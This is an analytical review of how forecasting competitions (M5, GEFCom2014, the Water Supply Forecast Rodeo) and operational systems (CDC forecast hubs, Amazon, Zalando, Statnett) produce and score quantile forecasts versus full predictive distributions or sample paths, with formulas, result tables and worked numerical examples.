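Researchers who propose a method usually choose the data, the competing methods and the score used to test it. In an open competition, the organisers make these choices, publish the past data and hide the outcomes. Hundreds of teams compete on the same task, so a method is less likely to lose just because nobody tuned it properly.

It is hard to tell from a competition's ranking why an entry won, because teams differ in their inputs, models and tuning as well as in how they produce quantiles. A score computed from listed quantiles ignores the rest of the distribution and the dependence between days.

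### The M5 competition

In the M5 Uncertainty competition, held in 2020 on the website Kaggle, 909 teams forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores in three US states. Teams had to forecast nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, for each of 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The quantiles were the median and both ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. Forecasts covered each of the next 28 days, about 10.8 million numbers per full set.

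Of the series, 30,490 were sales of one product in one store. The others were totals at eleven higher levels of aggregation, such as a department in one store, a product across all stores, or all sales together. For each series and quantile level, the scaled pinball loss is

$$\mathrm{SPL}_\tau=\frac{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+28}L_\tau\big(y_t,\hat Q_t(\tau)\big)}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|},$$

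where $n$ is the number of past days. The denominator is the average change in sales from one day to the next, which puts large and small series on a similar scale. The organisers averaged this loss over the nine quantile levels and gave more weight to series with higher recent revenue. They then gave all twelve aggregation levels equal weight. As Vermorel of the supply-chain software company Lokad points out in *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, the product-store series therefore made up only about 8% of the score, although they were 71% of all series.

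### How leading teams produced their quantiles

The winners, Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), scored 0.154 with gradient-boosted trees, as they describe in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top entries in this track either trained trees on the pinball loss or built quantiles from past forecast errors. The win is therefore good evidence for boosted trees, but not clearly for direct quantile forecasting.

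The runners-up, Mamonov, Golubyatnikov and colleagues, estimated a distribution and scored 0.159. They combined a histogram of past sales with a trend forecast and a machine-learning model of external factors, and used judgement to choose the combination for each level of aggregation. Rounding rules improved the score further (*GoodsForecast second-place solution in M5 Uncertainty track*, 2022).

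*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes the third-place entry. Nasios and Vogklis averaged single-number forecasts from several tree models and neural networks, used the result as the median, and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each quantile level. For total sales, the factors ran from 0.89 at level 0.005 to 1.14 at level 0.995. For one product in one store, they ran from 0.005 to 4.07. Nasios and Vogklis chose the factors by minimising the competition's loss over the last 28 days of the published data.

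A fixed factor is accurate only if the spread is proportional to the forecast, which is rarely true across both slow and fast sellers. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, the 0.975 quantile is three times the mean for a product that sells one unit a day, but only 1.4 times the mean for one that sells 25. For the product-store series, Nasios and Vogklis therefore gave the scaled forecasts a weight of 20% and quantiles of each product's past sales a weight of 80%. They say this correction got them into the winning places.

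The team in sixth place fitted a distribution by maximum likelihood and scored 0.162, only 5% worse than the winners. In *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021) model daily sales $y_t$ with a negative binomial distribution, whose mean is $\lambda_t=z_t l_t$ and whose variance is $(1+\theta)\lambda_t$. The factor $l_t$ reflects the weekday, month and events such as the Super Bowl, and the underlying level $z_t$ changes after each day's sales:

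$$z_{t+1}=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\alpha)\,z_t .$$

Suppose the underlying level is 2 units and Saturdays have a factor of 1.5, so the mean for Saturday is 3. If the store sells 6, the adjusted sales are 6/1.5 = 4, and with $\alpha$ = 0.1 the level rises to 2.2. To forecast, the team simulated 10,000 sample paths for the next 28 days and read each day's quantiles from them. No other team did better on the product-store series.

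The entry did less well on a product's total sales across several stores. Compared with ARIMA, one of the organisers' benchmarks, its loss was 13% lower for single stores, 8% lower for state totals and 6% lower for totals over all ten stores. This may be partly because the team added up the stores' paths as if they were independent. If ten stores have equally variable sales with a correlation of just 0.1 between each pair, the standard deviation of the total is 38% higher than under independence.

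### The same products under one measure

After the competition, Januschowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, compared leading entries with other methods on the product-store series. The comparison included MQCNN, a neural network that outputs quantiles directly, and DeepAR with two distribution families. The researchers also applied the Level Set Forecaster, described earlier, to the winning forecast from M5's separate competition for single-number forecasts. Their loss is on a different scale from the official score. The table gives its average over the nine quantile levels and its value at two of them.

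| Method | How it gets quantiles | Average | Level 0.5 | Level 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 winner | Boosted trees | 0.336 | 0.699 | 0.055 |
| DeepAR | Negative binomial distribution | 0.347 | 0.705 | 0.074 |
| MQCNN | Directly | 0.351 | 0.712 | 0.084 |
| M5 third place | Scaled point forecast and past quantiles | 0.354 | 0.747 | 0.074 |
| Level Set Forecaster | Past outcomes with similar predictions | 0.356 | 0.724 | 0.086 |
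| M5 second place | Combined empirical distribution | 0.357 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| DeepAR | Student-t distribution | 0.440 | 0.766 | 0.310 |

The two DeepAR rows differ only in the distribution family. Replacing the default Student-t with a negative binomial reduced the average loss by 21%, and the loss at level 0.995 by about three quarters. DeepAR with the negative binomial differed from MQCNN by only about 1%. A team that tried only DeepAR's default might have wrongly concluded that distribution forecasting was much worse than direct forecasting.

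The losses at the median probably reflect how each team handled whole numbers. About 68% of daily product-store sales were zero, so the true median was often zero while the mean was a small fraction. If sales are Poisson with a mean of 0.3, the expected loss at the median is 48% higher when forecasting the mean than when forecasting zero. Nasios and Vogklis used their point forecast as the median without correcting it. Mamonov and colleagues used rounding rules and had the lowest loss at the median among the top five entries.

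The two lowest quantile levels hardly tested forecasting skill on these series. The loss appears to be twice the pinball loss divided by total sales. If so, forecasting zero for every product would give a loss of 0.010 at level 0.005 and 0.050 at level 0.025. The winners' losses were also 0.010 and 0.050. The other four top teams did worse than zero forecasts at both levels, perhaps because any product can run out of stock.

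### Overdispersed sales and many zeros

Ziel (2021) argues in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that the most popular training objectives did not suit the competition's data. Nearly all the product-store series are overdispersed, with a variance greater than their mean, which a Poisson distribution does not allow. The Tweedie objective in tree-boosting software allows more variance, but trees trained on it predict only the mean and use the same dispersion parameter for every product and day. Distributional regression can model the spread as a separate function of the inputs.

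This criticism applies mainly to teams that read quantiles from a fitted Poisson or Tweedie distribution. Nasios and Vogklis also trained some of their models with a Tweedie objective, but they used those models only for the point forecast and took the spread from past data.

Ziel tested full predictive distributions by fitting seven families of count distributions with GAMLSS, the method from the online grocery study. The test covered only the product-store series and used the average pinball loss at the nine quantile levels, not the competition's score. The table shows how much lower each model's loss was than ARIMA's.

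| Distribution | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Family chosen separately for each group of products | 10.5% |
| Negative binomial | 8.4% |
| Poisson | 8.1% |
| Generalised Poisson | 7.9% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 3.4% |
| Geometric | 2.9% |
| Waring | −3.8% |
| Double Poisson | −3.9% |

According to Ziel, the best competition entries had a corresponding improvement of around 12% on these series. The GAMLSS models did well given that they were linear and did not use prices or holidays. Ziel also chose the distribution family for each group of products with a criterion that balances fit to the training data against the number of parameters. A retailer could make this choice before seeing the outcomes, whereas the grocery study identified the best family from costs in the test period.

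The gap between the Poisson and the negative binomial is surprisingly small for data whose main feature is overdispersion. One reason may be that quantiles of small counts are whole numbers, so different distributions often share them. Suppose a product's daily sales follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.5. A Poisson distribution with the same mean has the same quantiles at the seven lowest levels in the competition and differs only at 0.975 and 0.995, where it gives 3 and 4 units instead of 4 and 6. Using the Poisson would raise the total expected pinball loss by only 2%, but sales would exceed its 0.995 quantile on 1.8% of days instead of at most 0.5%.

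Zeros did not usually need a separate model either. A zero-inflated Poisson, which adds extra probability at zero, had the best value of Ziel's criterion for only about 6% of items. The seventh-place team used this distribution.

### What determined the M5 ranking

In *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition*, Chen, Gaba and colleagues (2022) evaluated the M5 forecasts separately by aggregation level and by quantile level, and compared the results with theoretical predictions. This breakdown is useful because a single overall score can hide large differences. The next table shows the official losses of de Rezende and colleagues at each quantile level.

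| Level | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 0.165 | 0.201 |
| 0.25 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.332 |
| 0.75 | 0.283 |
| 0.835 | 0.229 |
| 0.975 | 0.061 |
| 0.995 | 0.017 |

The five middle levels account for 89% of the total, and level 0.995 for about 1%. Halving its loss at level 0.995 would have improved the team's overall score only from 0.162 to 0.161. Teams therefore had little reason to work on the extreme quantiles, where the theory predicts the largest differences between direct and distribution forecasting.

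The equal weighting of aggregation levels also affected the ranking. *A solution for M5 Forecasting* (Chiew and Choong, 2022) describes a combination of boosted trees and DeepAR that finished 13th. When the organisers instead ranked the teams on each series and averaged the ranks, this entry came first and de Rezende and colleagues' entry came third. Chiew and Choong take this to mean that their forecasts were the most accurate for most series, but an entry can also get the best average rank by often finishing near the top. A retailer that restocks individual products might reasonably prefer these two entries to some that finished above them in the official ranking.

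The M5 ranking is based on a single 28-day period. *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), one attendee's notes, records a criticism by Chris Fry of Google, who said the results depended on what was unique about that period. Google evaluates its forecasts over a year, which includes every holiday. The organisers could learn little about the 0.995 quantile from a month without a major disruption, even with thousands of series, because an unusual day tends to affect many products at once.

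Lokad, where most of the sixth-place team had worked, argues that even a 5% lower pinball loss would make almost no noticeable financial difference to Walmart, because stockouts, promotions and uncertain delivery times matter more. It gives no calculation to support this. In the simple newsvendor problem, a 5% lower loss at the quantile level used to set stock would cut the combined cost of shortages and surpluses by 5%. But the M5 score averages the loss over nine levels, so a 5% better score does not necessarily bring that saving. The competition also used sales data, which understate demand when a shop runs out of stock.

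Daily quantiles are also limited for stocking because they don't give the distribution of a product's sales over a week. The sample paths of de Rezende and colleagues could provide this distribution, but the competition gave no credit for it. Ziel notes that full distributions provide more information for decisions, but considers it unclear whether forecasting quantiles directly or forecasting full distributions had the advantage in M5.

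### Energy competitions with 99 levels

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) asked for 99 percentiles of electricity load, electricity prices, wind power and solar power, and averaged the pinball loss over them. Its winners used several ways of producing so many quantiles:

- In the load and price tracks, Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec used quantile regression with smooth curves for the inputs. For load, they first forecast the distribution of temperature and then used temperature scenarios to forecast demand.
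- For wind power, Landry and colleagues trained a separate boosted model for each percentile and wind farm. With ten farms, this meant 990 models.
- For solar power, Huang and Perry made point forecasts with boosted trees and then used similar past cases to estimate the distribution around them.

Another load entry, by Haben and Giasemidis, combined quantile regression with kernel density estimation, whose percentiles cannot cross. One of the leading price entries included quantile regression averaging, the benchmark in the later studies of electricity prices. Direct methods therefore did well at forecasting 99 percentiles, at least when the score weighted every percentile equally.

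A later wind power competition depended less on a single test period. Teams forecast six successive two-month periods, and after each one the organisers released the outcomes for use as training data (Browell, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020, *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition*). The final score was the average pinball loss over each team's best five periods. Dropping the worst period protects a team from one technical mistake, but it could also hide a serious failure in the stormiest two months, when accurate extreme quantiles might matter most.

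### The Water Supply Forecast Rodeo

Entrants in the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo had to forecast the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of seasonal river flow at 26 sites in the western United States. Moshontz and Qi report in *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages* that 540 people took part. In one stage, the teams' models made forecasts during 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes. In another, the teams submitted cross-validated forecasts for 20 past years.

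The following table shows how the five overall prizewinners produced their quantiles.

| Place | Winner | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matthew Aeschbacher | Boosted trees for quantiles of the whole season and of each month |
| 2 | Roman Chernenko and Vitaly Bondar | One neural network with three quantile outputs |
| 3 | Rasyid Ridha | Boosted trees with pinball loss for 0.1 and 0.9 and a Tweedie loss for the middle forecast |
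| 4 | Christoph Molnar | Ten boosted models per quantile, with the outer quantiles adjusted to give 80% coverage |
| 5 | Piotr Rogiński | Boosted trees for each quantile, with the outer two corrected using a fitted distribution |

All five winners trained at least some quantiles directly. A full distribution had less to offer because there were only three quantiles to forecast, none of them extreme. But 20 seasons at one site include only about two above the 0.9 quantile, so the winners trained their models on all the sites together. This gives 520 combinations of site and season, about 52 of them above the 0.9 quantile. These provide less information than 52 independent seasons would, because a wet winter affects neighbouring rivers at the same time.

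Rogiński combined direct and distribution forecasting most explicitly. He used each reservoir's past flows to choose a family of distributions, centred the fitted distribution on the predicted median, and used it to correct the direct forecasts of the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. He also corrected quantiles that were out of order.

Some of Aeschbacher's models added up monthly quantiles to get the seasonal ones, which is correct only if high and low flows coincide perfectly across months. For example, if flows in each of a season's four months are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the monthly 0.9 quantiles add up to 503. The 0.9 quantile of the seasonal total is 451 if the months are independent and 481 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Melting snow from the same winter probably makes monthly flows rise and fall together, which reduces the error. Aeschbacher also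 combined these forecasts with direct seasonal ones in a regression that minimised the pinball loss, so the regression could correct a consistent overestimate.

The judges considered each model's originality and efficiency and the clarity of the written report as well as accuracy, so the order of the prizes does not rank the models by accuracy alone. Ridha had the lowest cross-validated loss, 79.5 thousand acre-feet, while most of the other winners scored between 85 and 90. Synthetic data made Ridha's training set five times as large, which improved both accuracy and the reliability of the intervals. Better snow estimates and other new data had already reduced the loss by about 5 since an earlier stage. The data therefore seem to explain more of Ridha's lead than the choice of loss function does.

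### Scoring probabilities instead of quantiles

In the AI Weather Quest, a real-time competition run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), teams submit a coarse distribution instead of quantiles. They forecast, several weeks ahead, the probability that temperature, pressure or rainfall will fall in each of five ranges that are equally likely in the long-run climate. The ranked probability score sums the squared errors of the forecast CDF at the four boundaries between the ranges, so it is a version of the CRPS with only four cut-offs.

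ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* announced results for the December–February season and released all the forecasts for other researchers to check. A model that outputs quantiles can enter by converting them to probabilities for the competition's ranges, so it can be compared directly with other entries. But the top range starts at the 0.8 quantile of the long-run climate. A forecast that gives this range a 30% chance gets the same score whether that 30% is mostly for a slightly warm week or for a record heatwave.

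## Forecasting systems in use

Competition organisers decide the form of the forecast for entrants, but health agencies, retailers and grid operators have to choose it themselves, and they discover its drawbacks by using it. Their accounts of what they chose and what problems they had are observational evidence, because few of them ran the alternative alongside for comparison.

### Disease forecasts with a shared list of quantiles

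In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The hub was meant to collect short-term forecasts from many teams in one comparable format, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. A probabilistic forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles, at levels 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99 (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). The hub took only seven quantiles for cases, according to *Chimeric forecasting*.

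*Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages of collecting forecasts as quantiles. These forecasts take little storage, can be scored against data, and can come from models that don't simulate epidemics.

The quantile format also makes it easy to pool forecasts. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub at first averaged the models' forecasts at each quantile level. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that it later took the median across models. If three models put the 0.9 quantile of weekly deaths at 400, 450 and 900, the average is 583 and the median is 450, so the one extreme forecast affects the median less. Both methods keep the pooled quantiles in order if each model's own quantiles are in order.

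The hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS). The 23 quantiles form a median $m$ and $R=11$ central intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome $y$ with probability $\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0),$$

and with the usual weights

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{R+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\alpha_r}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_r}\right).$$

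If a team forecasts a median of 200 deaths and a single 80% interval from 150 to 280, and 300 people die, the interval score is 130 + 10 × 20 = 330 and the WIS is (50 + 33)/1.5 = 55.3. Multiplying each interval score by $\alpha/2$ gives the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, so the WIS is twice the average pinball loss over the listed levels.

The WIS therefore only approximates the CRPS. For a correct normal forecast, the expected WIS with these 23 levels is 11% below the expected CRPS, partly because the list has extra levels in the tails, where pinball losses are small.

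### What the weekly quantiles could not answer

Suppose an epidemic will bring 1,000 hospital admissions in its peak week and 200 in each of the four other weeks, and each of the five weeks is equally likely to be the peak. The median is 200 in every week, so a chart of medians shows no peak. The 0.9 quantile is 1,000 in every week. The medians add up to 1,000 admissions and the 0.9 quantiles to 5,000, although the total is certain to be 1,800.

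Adding up state quantiles doesn't generally give the national quantile. If 50 states had independent, equally uncertain normal forecasts, adding up the ends of their 95% intervals would give a national interval about seven times too wide. Real epidemics spread between states, so the error would be smaller, but the state quantiles alone aren't enough to calculate it.

The US hub got round this by collecting national forecasts and cumulative deaths as separate targets. Similarly, CDC's influenza hub collects the probability that each week will be the peak and quantiles of the peak's height (*FluSight 2025-2026*). Forecasting the total or the maximum directly in this way works as long as the organisers know the questions in advance.

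The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub replaced quantiles with sample paths in mid-2022. Sherratt and colleagues studied one round, in which five teams supplied up to 100 paths for each target in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. They could use the paths to count and date peaks and to add up cases over any period. For example, 10% of the 5,920 paths had a total above the previous year's. They could not have calculated this figure from weekly quantiles, though it isn't the probability of any particular event because it pools different countries, outcomes and vaccination scenarios.

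Researchers can also reweight paths after teams submit them. Sherratt and colleagues compared each path with later data, gave the more accurate paths more weight, and updated the weights weekly using between four and 29 weeks of data. Reweighting mostly left the forecast range unchanged, but sometimes narrowed it by ruling out certain epidemic shapes. Weekly quantiles don't allow this because they don't show whether a high value in week 3 goes with a high value in week 20.

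Taking the median of the models' quantiles gave much less uncertainty than pooling all the models' paths, and it hid the high autumn and winter incidence that some models projected for Spain. Averaging the models' probabilities, using distributions rebuilt from the quantiles, gave almost the same result as pooling the paths. A hub that collects only quantiles can therefore avoid this false confidence by combining them differently.

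### Optional paths in the newer hubs

CDC's forecast hubs still collect quantiles and now accept sampled paths too. For the 2025–26 influenza season, quantiles of weekly hospital admissions remained the primary target, but teams could also submit sampled paths, exactly 100 per forecast. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* requires quantiles for admissions and accepts paths as an option.

The influenza hub tells teams to submit samples only if each one forms a connected path across the weeks, and not to generate samples afterwards from their quantiles. The documentation for Hubverse, a set of open-source standards and tools for such hubs, explains why. *Model output* says that quantiles summarise each forecast separately, while samples can record how several outcomes vary together. *Sample output type* adds that not every model can validly produce such samples. A model that simulates each week from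 the week before can produce connected paths, but one that draws every week independently cannot.

Anyone can use a copula to turn submitted quantiles into sample paths, as Hubverse did to make example data from old influenza forecasts. The dependence in these paths doesn't come from the forecasting team's own model, which is presumably why the influenza hub doesn't want them.

The quantiles are also worth keeping, because 100 samples give only a rough estimate of an extreme quantile. Most readers still see only weekly intervals. For example, in October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 admissions for the week ending 24 October, with an interval from 2,500 to 5,800.

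### Rebuilding a distribution from submitted quantiles

Some scores and pooling methods need a CDF or a density. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, estimate one from the submitted list. Ordinary curve fitting treats the error at each level as independent, but errors in sample quantiles are strongly related. The errors in the 0.5 and 0.55 quantiles, for example, have a correlation of about 0.9. Their model allows for this by assuming that

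$$F_\theta(\hat Q(p_i))\approx p_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)=\frac{\min(p_i,p_j)-p_ip_j}{n},$$

where $\hat Q(p_i)$ is the submitted quantile at level $p_i$ and $F_\theta$ is the unknown CDF, which they take to be a mixture of four normal distributions. The method estimates the parameters $\theta$ together with $n$, the size of the sample from which the quantiles supposedly came.

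In simulations with 23 quantiles, the method's 95% intervals mostly contained the true quantiles at least 95% of the time, while intervals from a model with independent errors fell far short of that rate. An older method based on the exact distribution of ordered observations did about as well. Fitting a smooth curve through the quantiles did worse in small samples, but in large ones it came closest to the true density on one of three measures.

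They then fitted their model to 180,312 influenza forecasts from 39 teams in the 2023–24 season, and compared the WIS of each submitted list with the CRPS of the fitted distribution. The correlation was near 0.9. Sixteen teams kept the same rank, and more than half moved by no more than three places.

The agreement that Wadsworth and Niemi regard as close is less impressive than it sounds, because the two scores measure almost the same thing and a faithful reconstruction should barely change the ranking. One possible cause of the differences in ranking is that they deleted quantiles equal to zero before fitting, which discards real information about small states in quiet weeks. Their assumption that the submitted quantiles contain sampling error is also questionable, because a team's 0.9 quantile is exactly what the team forecast unless it came from a limited number of simulations. Comparing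 the rankings doesn't show whether the fitted tails match what the teams believed.

### Forecasting demand for every delivery period

Amazon's supply chain needs forecasts of total demand over specific periods. A buyer who orders a product once a week and waits three weeks for it to arrive needs to know demand in the week that starts three weeks from now. Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues call the three weeks the lead time and the one week the span in *Distribution-Free Multi-Horizon Forecasting and Vending System*. Amazon's neural network forecasts quantiles of total demand for chosen pairs of lead time and span.

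The network learns from past totals, so the system does not have to convolve forecasts or assume how weeks depend on each other. Lokad's software convolves forecasts of the parts, which requires an assumption about dependence but lets users add up quantities that nobody listed in advance.

Forecasting quantiles directly for every period requires many targets. A 52-week horizon contains 1,378 possible periods, or 12,402 numbers per product at nine quantile levels. Amazon forecasts only a fixed set of periods and interpolates the rest, using a weighted average of the quantiles for three nearby periods. The interpolation error can be small. For example, if weekly demand is independent and normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, averaging the 0.9 quantiles for four and eight weeks gives 661.9, while the true value for six weeks is 662.8.

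Amazon uses the same demand forecasts for different decisions. Its buyers mostly use quantiles at or above the median, while staff deciding whether to mark down slow-selling products use the 0.1 quantile or lower. Amazon's earlier system forecast only the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles and passed a gamma distribution, shifted and cut off at zero, through both. The new system forecasts nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, joins them with straight lines and adds exponential tails. Quenneville-Bélair and colleagues trained both versions on three years of demand for millions of US products and tested them on the following year.

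| Quantile level | Change in pinball loss with the new system |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | −62.1% |
| 0.01 | −33.1% |
| 0.1 | −2.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.9% |
| 0.9 | −1.7% |
| 0.97 | −1.9% |
| 0.99 | −4.7% |
| 0.998 | −23.9% |

The gains are largest far from the two levels that the old system forecast. A second comparison, on ten thousand products, weighted each level and span by how often buyers use them. The new method reduced the weighted loss by 8.2%, and a gamma distribution fitted through the 0.5 and 0.995 quantiles reduced it by 6.4%. The old system could therefore have achieved most of the improvement by keeping the gamma distribution and choosing a better second quantile. Neither comparison included a distribution trained on the log score or CRPS, so they don't establish that direct forecasting was the better choice.

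Quantile crossing caused little trouble, and Quenneville-Bélair and colleagues found that sorting the quantiles was enough to fix it. Contradictions between the forecast totals for overlapping periods were harder to fix, and human corrections make them worse. If a planner expects a promotion and raises the median for one week from 100 to 1,000, a forecast of 500 for the five-week period containing that week no longer makes sense.

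To repair this, they go back to sample paths. They draw weekly values from the forecast distributions and accept or reject each draw according to how sharply the product's demand has changed from week to week in the past. They then give path $x_l$ a weight $\pi_l$, choosing the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{j,k}\left|\sum_{l:\,g_j(x_l)\le Q_{jk}}\pi_l-p_k\right|,$$

where $g_j(x_l)$ is the path's total over period $j$ and $Q_{jk}$ is the forecast quantile of that total at level $p_k$. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and an extra condition enforces the planner's correction. Quantiles from the weighted paths cannot contradict each other, because they all describe one joint distribution.

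In their test, they multiplied the median and 0.9 quantile for one week by ten and assumed that demand also rose tenfold. Compared with correcting that week alone, the repair reduced the loss by 84% at the median and 57% at level 0.9, but increased it by 55% at 0.995 and 141% at 0.998. They did not test cases where the planner's adjustment was wrong.

### Simulating the stock decision

The online fashion retailer Zalando has a planning tool that recommends when merchants should restock and how much they should order. The best decision depends on returns, delivery delays, storage fees and later orders as well as on demand. Zalando's *Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system* (2025) describes a two-step design that first forecasts the uncertain inputs and then uses simulation to search for a good ordering policy.

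*Paper Announcement* (Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week simulation. In each simulated week, the program draws demand from the quantile forecasts, fills orders from stock, adds deliveries and returns, and places a new order if stock has fallen below a threshold. It draws delivery times from a gamma distribution. After thousands of runs for each candidate policy, it selects the policy with the lowest 0.75 quantile of total cost.

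No one could sensibly train a model to forecast that cost quantile directly, because it differs for every policy and most of the candidate policies have never been used. Zalando's tool gets its demand quantiles by putting intervals, based on past errors, around a single-number forecast, not by training on pinball loss.

The company tested the tool on about two million articles from about 800 merchants between October 2023 and September 2024. The table shows the estimated increase in the value of goods sold, compared with the merchants' own decisions, and the share of demand that the stock would have met.

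| Demand forecast | Policy chosen by | Increase in sales value | Demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | 0.75 quantile of cost | 22.1% | 91.1% |
| Quantiles | Average cost | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Single number | 0.75 quantile of cost | 6.4% | 85.0% |

Replacing the single-number forecast with quantiles added almost 16 percentage points. This gain came from accounting for uncertainty in demand, so it doesn't show whether quantiles or a fitted distribution would have been better. The ordering rule mattered about as much as the forecast. With the same data, a simple newsvendor rule raised sales value by only 5.1%.

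These gains are also simulated and assume that merchants follow every recommendation. Presbitero and colleagues say that actual results will depend on how consistently merchants do so. Part of the increase consists of sales that the company estimated merchants had lost when they ran out of stock.

The simulated results also depend on how demand in one week relates to the next, which separate weekly quantiles don't determine.

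### Intervals for a power cable

In March 2026, Statnett, which runs Norway's power grid, published an account of how it chose a forecasting method for the cables between Norway and Denmark. A market for balancing power changes the flow on these cables shortly before each delivery period. Statnett must check for overloads before it knows the market's result, so it forecasts the change in flow and uses an 80% interval to generate scenarios.

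Most textbook distributions are poorly suited to the data. The cables' spare capacity puts a hard limit on the change in each direction. This limit is often 300 megawatts (MW), because the flow may ramp by at most 30 MW a minute and must be able to return to plan within ten minutes, but it is sometimes zero. Outcomes therefore cluster at the limits, and the uncertainty can disappear from one quarter-hour to the next.

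Statnett compared ten methods on about 58 days of new data. For an 80% interval, the interval score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The table shows six of the methods, and its last row shows the result of using the capacity limits as the interval.

| Method | Average width (MW) | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with pinball loss | 151 | 80% | 218 |
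| Conformal, width depends on inputs | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| Conformal, constant width | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Bayesian network, asymmetric Laplace | 180 | 76% | 308 |
| Bayesian network, normal | 220 | 80% | 318 |
| Errors from the latest 20 periods | 148 | 56% | 413 |
| Capacity limits | 304 | 100% | 304 |

The boosted trees clearly had the best score. Three methods in the table had 80% coverage, but their scores ranged from 218 to 318 because only the trees narrowed the interval when the flow was predictable and widened it when it wasn't. The trees' intervals could also end at zero, which suits a flow whose direction is often easier to predict than its size. A further adjustment for coverage made little difference because coverage was already right. Cutting the intervals off at the known capacity limits lowered the score to 214.

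Statnett concludes that assumptions about the distribution fit its data poorly. That is plausible, but the test can't separate the effect of the assumed distribution from the effect of the model used with it. The Bayesian networks' point forecasts missed by 66 to 67 MW on average, compared with about 49 MW for boosted trees. A fairer comparison would have used boosted trees that output a distribution with a separate probability for values exactly at each limit.

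Statnett did not use the CRPS, partly because several of the methods produce only an interval and partly because Statnett converts any distribution to an interval anyway. Scoring the intervals is sensible because the system will use them. But an interval for each cable does not show how flows on several cables vary together, and an overload elsewhere in the grid may depend on their combined flows.

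In all these systems, the form of the forecast depended on the question it had to answer. Statnett wanted a range for one flow, so quantiles were enough. They were also enough for Amazon, which wanted totals over known periods, until its planners began to edit the forecasts. Zalando had to compare untried policies and the European hub wanted to study whole epidemics, so both needed simulated futures.
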